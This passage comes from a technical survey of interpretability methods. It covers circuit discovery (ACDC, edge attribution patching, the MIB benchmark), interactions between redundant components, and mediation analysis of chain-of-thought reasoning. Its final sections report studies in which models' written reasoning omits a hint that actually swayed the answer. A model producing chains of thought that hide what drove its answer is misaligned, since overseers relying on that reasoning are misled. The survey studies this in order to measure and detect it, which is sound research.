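ACDC still needs about one pass per edge for each prompt, but it replaces an infeasible search over sets of edges with a single sweep through the edges. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model has to continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

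ACDC's results depend on the order in which it tests edges and on the signal it uses to replace them. In one task, changing the order changed the circuit. This can happen with an OR rule, where either of two edges is enough. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, because the other still works, and then must keep the other. ACDC did poorly on two tiny transformers with known circuits when the replacement signals came from a second input, but it recovered one of those circuits perfectly when it used zeros.

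More recent work tries to learn the search procedure. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single pruning policy on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small. The policy finds a circuit for each of them and for one more behaviour it was not trained on.

### Estimating every connection at once

Gradients reduce the cost much further. The previous estimate for a whole component multiplied the change in its output by the slope of Y. Edge attribution patching, which the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits to Syed and colleagues, does the same for each edge. For an edge from component u to component v,

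Necessary effect ≈ (z_u(x1) − z_u(x0)) · g_v(x1)

Here z_u is the output of u, g_v(x1) is the slope of Y with respect to the input of v in the run on x1, and the dot is the dot product. The term in brackets is the exact change in the input of v when the edge is severed, because the residual stream is a sum. Only the effect of this change on Y is an estimate. Using the slope from the run on x0 gives the sufficient effect.

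Two forward passes give the output of every component and one backward pass gives every slope, so each pair of prompts needs three passes instead of more than 32,000.

A linear estimate has no interaction terms, so the scores of the edges leaving a component always add up to the component's score. Exact effects often don't add up this way, as in the three-path network with a total effect of 7.

The estimate is worst where the output has levelled off. Suppose Y = 1/(1 + e^(5 − 10m)) and the signal m goes from 0 to 1. Y rises from 0.0067 to 0.9933, so the true effect is 0.987. But the slope at m = 1 is only 0.066, and because m changes by 1, the estimate is also 0.066. A researcher who relied on it would discard a connection that determines Y.

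Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope at several points between the two inputs:

Effect ≈ (M(x1) − M(x0)) · average slope between M(x0) and M(x1)

Averaging the slope at m = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives 0.991, very close to the truth.

One common way to choose the intermediate points is to blend the activations layer by layer, which takes about 60 passes for five points in a 12-layer model. The other is to blend the two inputs' word vectors, which takes about five passes but changes every component at the same time. Its slopes therefore come from runs in which the other routes have also partly changed, so the result is closer to Kawakami and Tian's cumulative effect, which also adds up small steps from one input to the other, than to the necessary or the sufficient effect.

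Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with exact patching. They scored heads and neurons instead of edges, but the estimates rest on the same linear assumption. For the five components with the largest true effects, they calculated the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Single slope | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
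|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% |

More points help a lot on some tasks but only a little on others. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the later network responds to the change, so corrections based on the patched component's own curvature made the estimates worse. In GPT-2 small, exact patching ranked one of the two previous-token heads in the indirect-object circuit 7th, but the single-slope estimate ranked it 27th and understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

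Their remedy adds a term for the curvature of the whole downstream network. It cut the error on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task to 3.0% when applied in five small steps. They also ran it on an 8-billion-parameter model, where they estimated that integrated gradients for each head would take about 25 days of processor time per task. Applying the remedy in a single step can overshoot, and on the Pythia task this more than doubled the error, to 47.5%.

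### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Accurate scores for individual edges do not guarantee a good circuit, because the edges have to work together. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for comparing whole circuits. One of its two tracks covers indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

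The benchmark keeps a circuit's edges, gives all the others the signal from the paired input, and calculates

Faithfulness = (Y(circuit) − Y(no edges)) / (Y(whole model) − Y(no edges))

A circuit that matches the model has a faithfulness of 1. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, so that its score doesn't depend on one choice of threshold. The "circuit–model distance" is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across these sizes, and lower is better. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. For this model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it, and higher is better.

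| Method | Known circuit | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Edge attribution, single slope | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Edge attribution, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
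| Attribution to whole components | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run |

Edge attribution with blended inputs did best on average. Selecting whole components did badly, partly because including a component means counting all the edges that leave it.

Exact patching was nearly perfect on GPT-2 small but poor on Qwen, and on the known circuit it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. They also point out that the effects of cutting edges separately may not predict the effect of cutting many together. The benchmark measures how well a ranking of single edges turns into a working circuit, so it doesn't show that gradient estimates are more accurate than the exact effects they approximate.

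The rankings also depend on what replaces the severed signals. On the GPT-2 task, edge attribution scored 0.03 with signals from the paired input and 0.28 with average signals, but the benchmark evaluates circuits with paired inputs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks because changing the replacement can reverse the methods' ranking.

Later entries improved on these results, but no single method was best overall. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition on the benchmark's private test data. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept edges whose scores had a consistent sign across resampled data and replaced greedy selection with an optimisation over the whole set. On the same data, their method did better than the blended-input method on the Qwen indirect-object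 task, with a distance of 0.01 compared with 0.02, but worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, with 0.45 compared with 0.14.

Another entry combined several scoring methods and did best on a different measure, the average faithfulness across circuit sizes. It scored 2.43 on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, compared with 1.85 for the blended-input method. A score above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components such as the negative name movers. Such a score is useful for finding what supports an answer, but it doesn't mean the circuit matches the model more closely. A third entry scored paths from input to output. Its distance was 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen, not far below the random baseline.

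Nearly all these comparisons need matched pairs of prompts. *Beyond Patching* notes that such pairs are easy to generate from templates but much harder to construct for natural text or multi-step behaviour.

### Connections between features

Even an exact circuit of heads and MLPs can be hard to interpret, because most of these components have several roles. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply the same methods to smaller units. They use sparse autoencoders to rewrite each activation in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, as

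activation = f1·v1 + f2·v2 + … + constant + error

Each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. The error is the part of the signal that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Treating both the features and the errors as nodes in the network keeps the sum equal to the original signal.

The search then runs as before. Gradients estimate the effect of each node for a pair of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a threshold removes nodes with weak effects. A similar estimate scores the edges between the remaining nodes. The single-slope formula was accurate for most features but underestimated the effects of those in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten points.

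They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, using data adapted from Finlayson and colleagues. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Disabling a few feature nodes destroyed the behaviour, while the same effect required disabling hundreds of neurons. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret.

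The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, because a single error node can carry as much information as a whole activation. When the researchers removed the residual-stream errors, performance dropped severely. Some of what the small circuits explain therefore passes through nodes that nobody can interpret.

One circuit, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", has 86 nodes, few enough to describe in full. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause and carry the subject's number past it. But the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so this description covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

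Marks and colleagues later found circuits for thousands of behaviours that a clustering program had picked out, and edited a classifier by removing features from its circuit. In both cases they had single inputs rather than matched pairs, so they set each feature to zero and measured how much the output depended on it overall.

Researchers still disagree about whether sparse features are the best small units. The benchmark's other track tests how well methods locate a variable that the researcher specified in advance, such as the carried digit in an addition. On that task, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons, and directions learned from labelled examples did best.

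## Handling several mediators that interact

Patching usually tests components or connections one at a time. If two attention heads can each do the same job, cutting either one barely changes the behaviour because the other still does the job, so both look unnecessary. This is the OR rule again, except that the alternative route is now another of the components being tested. A researcher who discarded every component with a small necessary effect would discard both heads and lose the behaviour.

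*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two problems for methods that change one part of a network at a time. First, an effect can have several causes, each sufficient by itself. Second, the output can depend on part B, and part B on part A, without the output depending on part A.

### Several sufficient causes

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing just one throw doesn't change the outcome, and neither throw has a necessary effect. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

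In Mueller's neural version, one neuron responds to geographical terms, another responds to political terms, and both feed a third that predicts the names of countries. When a text contains both kinds of term, either neuron alone may bring the third close to its maximum, so removing one changes little. When a text is about rivers, only the geographical neuron is active, so removing it has a visible effect. Mueller therefore recommends testing on varied data.

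In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's hits nothing. The best-known example in a language model is the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. These attention heads compensate when the main name movers are removed. McGrath and colleagues named such self-repair the Hydra effect.

Mueller expects single cuts to find the cause that acts first and to miss only the backup. But if the backup makes up for the whole loss, cutting the first cause has no effect either, as with the bottle, so single cuts can miss both. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

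Mueller also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each component's share can be measured.

### Chains in which dependence stops

A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

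Let x1 be the boulder's presence and x0 its absence, and let M be 1 if the hiker ducks and Y be 1 if the hiker survives. Then Y(x0), Y(x1) and Y(x0, M(x1)) are all 1, but Y(x1, M(x0)) is 0 because a hiker who doesn't duck the boulder dies. The total effect is 0, the direct effect is −1 and the necessary indirect effect is 1. The boulder endangers the hiker directly but also saves the hiker by causing the ducking. A search that kept only events with a total effect on survival would keep the ducking and drop the boulder, leaving the ducking unexplained.

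Mueller found a gap of this kind in Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues had produced a circuit of sparse features for continuing numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a series, but no earlier features that led to it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer. The new circuit starts with features for particular numbers. These feed features for lists of numbers in any order, which feed features for increasing sequences.

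When A affects B and B affects C, A is certain to affect C if A can set B to every value it can take and every path from A to C runs through B. The whole residual stream after a layer can be such a bottleneck, but a single head or neuron rarely is. An arrow in a circuit diagram is therefore evidence only about the two components it joins, unless the method has measured the arrow's effect on the output.

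Keeping every local dependence would make circuits enormous. Mueller's second search also found features for numbered citations, which probably reflect the texts in the sample more than how the model counts. Components that change the output may be enough for someone who wants to edit or prune a model, but explaining how the model builds an intermediate feature, or predicting how it will generalise, also requires some of the local dependences.

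### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out what the other components do to a single component's score. They use NIE for the necessary effect, PIE for the sufficient effect and INT for the interaction, so their identity NIE = PIE + INT reads

Necessary = sufficient + interaction

Noising therefore combines what a component does alone with what it does only because other routes have changed too.

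The residual stream is a sum, which makes it possible to say how large the interaction can be. Let z0 be the stream on x0 at the point where the component writes to it. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between x0 and x1, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses the component. If Ψ is the function that turns the stream into the outcome, the four runs give

Y(x0) = Ψ(z0)

Y(x0, M(x1)) = Ψ(z0 + δ_M)

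Y(x1, M(x0)) = Ψ(z0 + δ_B)

Y(x1) = Ψ(z0 + δ_M + δ_B)

These are the corners of a parallelogram. Both indirect effects measure what happens when the stream moves by δ_M, but the sufficient effect starts from z0 and the necessary effect from z0 + δ_B. They can differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M changes as the stream moves along δ_B. A change in slope is a second derivative, so adding up these changes over the parallelogram gives

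Interaction = δ_M · H δ_B

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|Interaction| ≤ (length of δ_M) × (length of δ_B) × (greatest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram)

For a one-dimensional example, let Ψ(z) = z² and z0 = 0, and suppose the component moves z by 1 and the bypass moves it by 3. The output is 0 with neither change, 1 with only the component's, 9 with only the bypass's, and 16 with both. The sufficient effect is 1 and the necessary effect is 16 − 9 = 7. The second derivative of z² is 2, so the formula gives an interaction of 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, which equals the difference between the two effects. If Ψ levelled off, the second derivative would be negative and the necessary effect would be smaller than the sufficient effect, as happens with redundant components.

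The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass has the same value on both inputs. It is also zero if the effects of the two movements add, as they do when Ψ is linear over the parallelogram.

The bound suggests the two effects should agree when x0 and x1 are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by each effect and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

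| Task | Change of prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Singular to plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Profession to "man" or "woman" | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Larger number | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
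| Indirect objects | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Larger number | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The choice of effect hardly matters for agreement, but for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium, a head's rank by one effect is almost unrelated to its rank by the other. This pattern also explains why Vig and colleagues saw little difference between the two effects in their pronoun experiment, where the prompts differed only in "she" or "he".

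Choosing similar prompts reduces the interaction, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. If the two names in the indirect-object sentence swap places, one name still appears twice, so the swap has little effect on heads that detect the repetition. None of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 by necessary indirect effect. With three unrelated names, one of these heads ranks second.

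Some benchmarks happen to contain little interaction between mediators. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, which gives researchers a model with a known circuit. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so effects usually add. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. A method can do well on these models without handling interaction, so a good score is weak evidence of how it would perform on trained language models.

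### Heads that drop out of each ranking

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then examined the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small head by head, using 1,000 pairs of prompts in which x0 had three unrelated names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the heads are ranked from 1 (most positive effect) to 144 (most negative).

| Head | Role | Sufficient (rank) | Interaction | Necessary (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
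| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
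| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

L9H9 alone can raise the logit difference more than any other single head, but the interaction cancels almost nine tenths of this effect when the rest of the network also runs on x1. Supplying L9H6's signal alone raises the logit difference by 1.085, yet removing that signal from the full run also raises it, by 0.473. As a result, L9H6 ranks third from the bottom by necessary effect, even though it is one of the circuit's three name movers.

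The sufficient ranking misses different heads. Most of the duplicate-token, induction, previous-token and S-inhibition heads have almost no effect in a run on a sentence with no repeated name, because the other signals they work with are missing. All nine heads in the first three groups are in the top 26 by necessary effect, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by sufficient effect.

The top 26 heads by necessary effect include 19 of the published circuit's 26 heads, and the top 26 by sufficient effect include 14. Together the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's heads, but also up to 19 heads from outside it. The three circuit heads missing from both lists lower the logit difference by either measure. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their necessary effect would put all three in the top 14.

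These averages are precise because they come from 1,000 pairs, but they describe individual prompts poorly. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the sufficient effect across prompts is larger than its average.

### Interactions within a set

Single scores also fail to predict what happens when researchers cut several components together, which is how they usually test a circuit. Let loss(C) be the fall in Y when a run on x1 uses the activations from x0 for every component in the set C. For one component this is the necessary effect. For two,

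loss(A and B) = loss(A) + loss(B) + cross-interaction(A, B)

The cross-interaction is the change in the loss from cutting A when B is already cut, and it is the same if A and B trade places. With three components, the total loss includes a cross-interaction for each of the three pairs and another for the part that appears only when all three are cut. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for sets of any size, with one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. A set of n components therefore has 2^n − n − 1 cross-interactions, which is more than 67 million for the 26 heads of the circuit.

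The signs are easy to confuse. Suppose A and B are the only two routes to the output:

| Rule | loss(A) | loss(B) | loss(A and B) | Cross-interaction | Interaction for A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

When two components are redundant, each component's own interaction is negative, because it adds less when the other is already active. The cross-interaction is positive, because each component matters more when the other is gone.

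Two MLPs in GPT-2 small illustrate the OR pattern in the task where the model completes a sentence about how long a war lasted with a year later than the starting year. Earlier research had described the early MLPs mainly as a chain, in which each one uses the output of those before it. Replacing the output of MLP 1 with its average over prompts whose starting year ended in 01 lowered the score by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Each MLP therefore partly compensates for the loss of the other, an overlap that had gone unnoticed because no one had tested the two together.

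Cutting a large group of heads can have less effect than cutting only some of them. Cutting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but cutting all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The larger cut had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

The decomposition accounts for the difference if we treat the circuit as one component and the other 118 heads as another. Cutting the 118 while the circuit was intact lowered the logit difference by 1.44, and the cross-interaction was −2.52:

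4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

(The remaining 0.01 is rounding.) The other heads add 1.44 points in favour of the right name when the circuit is in place. Once the circuit is cut, their contribution becomes 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08, so they push the model towards the wrong name and removing them helps. The usual test of a circuit cuts only what lies outside it, so it would show the 1.44 but not reveal that the same heads do harm once the circuit is gone.

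### Which backups are really backups?

Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backup name movers because each had a direct effect above a 2% threshold once the name movers were disabled. Only four of the eight (L10H10, L10H6, L10H1 and L9H0) behave like name movers. All four have a negative interaction, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers' work. If so, cutting the name movers should increase the four heads' necessary effects.

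Three of the four backup heads that closely resemble name movers, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, mattered about as much with the name movers as without them. Their cross-interactions with the name movers were all smaller than 0.02. The effect of the fourth, L10H6, was 0.10 larger without the name movers. The largest changes were in backups that don't closely resemble name movers. Without the name movers, L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

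A component's effect can depend on other components even when its own interaction is near zero, which would normally suggest that it doesn't. L11H2's own interaction is 0.002, but its cross-interaction with the name movers is 0.596. A component's own interaction compares a network in which everything else has changed with one in which nothing else has, so dependences on different components can cancel. Vaidyanathan and colleagues hope that measuring interactions will show when researchers can trust single scores without searching through combinations, but a value near zero is not enough to show this.

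The sign of an interaction can also mislead. Induction heads and negative name movers both interact positively with S-inhibition heads, but the effects differ. Cutting an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads contribute less to the right answer, as in an AND rule, while it makes the negative name movers do less harm. For example, cutting the S-inhibition head L8H6 halves the harm done by each of the two negative name movers.

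Gong and colleagues reached a more favourable result for the original eight labels. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of components the researcher already knows. For every other head, it measures how much cutting that head changes the model's output distribution, both with the known set in place and with it removed. It then ranks the heads by how much larger the change is when the set is removed. With the three name movers as the known set, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. For the best score computed from the intact model alone, the figure was 66.5%.

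The two findings are compatible. Most heads in GPT-2 small have almost nothing to do with this task, so a backup can outrank nearly all of them with only a very small increase. Gong and colleagues also measured the whole output distribution, not just the two names. Their ranking is good evidence about where to look for backups, but it doesn't show that every head near the top compensates for much.

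They tested compensation more directly by removing the name movers while holding their top eight heads at the outputs from before the removal. This kept the eight heads from responding, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

Another approach is to stop the backups from responding while measuring the main components. In the story of the bottle, this means asking what would happen without Suzy's throw if Billy's rock still hit nothing. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, do this by holding chosen later components, which they call witnesses, at their values from the run on x1:

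Y(x1) − Y(x1, M(x0), W(x1))

where W stands for the witnesses. Measured without witnesses, the backup group had a necessary effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. With witnesses the order reversed, to 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

As in path patching, the measured effect excludes anything that passes through the frozen components. This suits name movers, which write directly to the output, but it would be a poor way to measure duplicate-token heads, which act through later heads. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore averages over many random choices of which components to freeze (the witnesses).

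### Measuring both effects and limiting the search

The cheapest precaution is to measure both indirect effects for every component and report the interaction with them, since four runs per pair of prompts provide all three. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply this to connections. Because noising can miss inputs to an OR rule and denoising can miss inputs to an AND rule, they run both searches and sort the connections by where they turn up:

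| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | Additive |

In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, connections that met in an OR rule almost always came from heads with the same function, while those in an AND rule typically came from heads with different functions. Removing a circuit found by combining both searches damaged the behaviour more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone, but the combined search's circuits were no better at reproducing the behaviour. The sorting depends on how many connections each search keeps. If one keeps far more than the other, additive connections end up in the AND or OR group, so Chen and colleagues keep the numbers equal.

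Both effects still come from changing one component at a time, so they can miss redundancy among three or more components. If any two of three components are enough to produce a behaviour, neither cutting one nor restoring one has any effect. Finding such a group requires changing several components together, and there are far too many possible sets to test them all.

Prior knowledge of a circuit can reduce the number of combinations to a manageable level. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) selects ten heads from five known roles in the indirect-object circuit and tests all 1,024 combinations, which took about 21 minutes on a single processor. It finds that some heads, including L9H9, score near or below zero when patched individually but contribute substantially in pairs. The search can't detect interactions with heads outside the ten.

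Conditional co-ablation requires less prior knowledge because the researcher supplies only the main components. It needs two runs per candidate head and two more for reference, or 284 for the remaining 141 heads of GPT-2 small. However, the researcher has to choose the right main components. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads whose ablation did similar damage, the true backups outranked other heads only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The method was also less precise outside the circuit it was designed on. In twelve tests of other mechanisms and prompts, its ranking agreed with measured compensation in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

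*Slaying the Hydra* tries to do without such knowledge by learning which sets to test. Its program, JuntaLearner, starts with large random sets of heads, measures the necessary effect of each set, and favours heads that appear in sets with large effects. The sets shrink as training proceeds, which separates the heads that matter from those that only happened to be in the same set. In all three models tested, this did better than training on single heads throughout.

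JuntaLearner did only slightly better than exact single-head scores, averaging 0.65 against 0.64 over fifteen combinations of model and task. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, with more weight on small circuits. Choosing the best settings for each task raised JuntaLearner's average to 0.67. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed made the circuits worse in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1, even though doing so had returned the name movers to first place. The clearer gain was in speed on Llama 3.1, the largest model, where the slowest task took about 15 minutes instead of 97. Exact single-head patching was faster on the two smaller models.

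## Treating written reasoning or an agent's actions as the mediator

So far each mediator has been a set of numbers inside a single run of a network, but a reasoning model also writes out a chain of thought before it answers. It produces each token in a separate forward pass that takes the earlier tokens as input. The prompt can affect the answer by changing the text of the chain, or directly, because the model can still read the prompt when it answers. An agent, a model that takes a series of actions such as searching files or calling other software, has the same structure, with its later actions in place of the chain.

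### Crossing prompts and chains

Let x0 be a multiple-choice question and x1 the same question with a hint in front, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The mediator M is the model's chain of thought, and Y is the probability the model gives to B as its final answer. A researcher has the model write a chain for each prompt, then measures Y for all four pairings of prompt and chain, with the chain placed after the prompt. The values here are invented.

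| Prompt | Chain written for | Quantity | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | No hint | Y(x0) | 0.05 |
| Hint | No hint | Y(x1, M(x0)) | 0.60 |
| No hint | Hint | Y(x0, M(x1)) | 0.55 |
| Hint | Hint | Y(x1) | 0.95 |

The total effect is 0.90, the direct effect 0.55, the sufficient indirect effect 0.50 and the necessary indirect effect 0.35. The interaction is −0.15. Each route alone raises the probability of B above one half. The probability cannot rise by both amounts, which sum to more than 1, so the routes overlap as in an OR rule.

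If the model samples its tokens, it could write many different chains for each prompt, and each quantity becomes an average over them. Many studies avoid this by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, but the resulting chain may be unlike most of those the model would write when sampling.

Only the text of the chain of thought counts as the mediator. While the model processes that text, it can still attend to the hint in the prompt, and anything it computes at those token positions but doesn't write down belongs to the direct effect. A large direct effect therefore doesn't rule out computation at those positions.

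### Hints that the chain never mentions

A common test of chain-of-thought faithfulness adds a hint and looks at the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option. In those cases, a chain that doesn't mention the hint counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint can change the answer through the chain even when the chain doesn't mention it.

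The experiments used three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, a line of XML metadata containing an answer, and black squares that marked the right option in worked examples and the hinted option in the question. The hint always pointed to an option the model had not chosen without it. Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma 3 4B were tested on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, and on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B were tested on only OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. In the three smaller models, about 80% or more of the switched answers came with a chain of thought that would count as unfaithful under the usual test.

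For chains that don't mention the hint, they measured the direct effect and the "natural indirect effect". Their indirect effect is the sufficient one, because only the chain changes and the prompt stays free of the hint. With the professor's hint, the 95% interval for the indirect effect excluded zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets. So a chain can make the professor's answer more likely even when neither the chain nor the prompt mentions the professor.

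The relative size of the direct and indirect effects varied with the hint and the model. With the professor's hint, the direct effect was significantly larger in Gemma on both sets of science questions, while the indirect effect was larger in Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata reveals the answer outright, so the chain only justifies it afterwards, and that the chain plays a larger part in producing the answer when the hint is the subtler black squares. But the professor's hint reveals the answer just as plainly as the metadata, and neither effect was consistently larger with it.

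Chains of thought also worked by lowering the probability of the other options. In one example, the model considered glaciers and grasslands without the hint but left them out of its chain when given the hint.

In Qwen-3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect on both datasets. The chain written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than the chain written without it, so any switch to that answer came from the hint's direct effect or from the interaction between the hint and the chain. The drop can't exceed the hinted answer's starting probability, which is usually low for an option the model didn't choose.

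The same runs also give the necessary indirect effect:

Necessary = Y(x1) − Y(x1, M(x0))

The direct effect already uses the second term, and the first is the probability of the hinted answer in the ordinary hinted run. The difference between the two would matter to a developer who wanted to neutralise hints by restoring the chain to what it would have been without them. In the invented example, restoring the chain would remove 0.35 of the hint's total effect of 0.90, although the chain alone can produce an effect of 0.50.

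The study used a second language model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge whether a chain gave the hint as a reason. Compared with human labels on 100 chains, the judge had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These figures fit a sample in which 16 chains mentioned the hint and the judge found 5 of them, while wrongly flagging 9 others. It would then have labelled the remaining 86 chains as not mentioning the hint, 11 of them wrongly. The mediation results probably depend less on the judge, because Zaman and Srivastava seem to have selected chains for that analysis by searching for hint-related words. They left out Qwen-3-32B on OpenbookQA with the professor's hint because none of its chains lacked such words.

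### How the effect builds up along a chain

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured the sufficient effect of part of a chain of thought. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a professor's hint and picked 40 on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it after each sentence in turn, placed the text before the cut after the question without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times.

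The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually along the chain, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to double-check. The word "Wait", which often marks such a check, appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint.

How early in the chain the wrong answer becomes likely depends on the kind of hint. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) applied the procedure to 40 silent chains from the same model. Half came from questions with a fabricated clinical claim in favour of a wrong answer, and half from questions with a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% after 35% of the chain with the fabricated claim, and after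 72% with the bare assertion.

Both studies selected chains that had ended in the hinted answer. A chain that ended there without a hint would also make that answer more likely when transplanted, so the curves probably overstate how much of the hint's average effect passes through the text. A fairer estimate would transplant randomly chosen chains from hinted and unhinted runs and subtract the unhinted average from the hinted one. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that, without chains from clean questions for comparison, the late rise may partly reflect a general tendency to settle on an answer late.

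### Removing, replacing and altering the text

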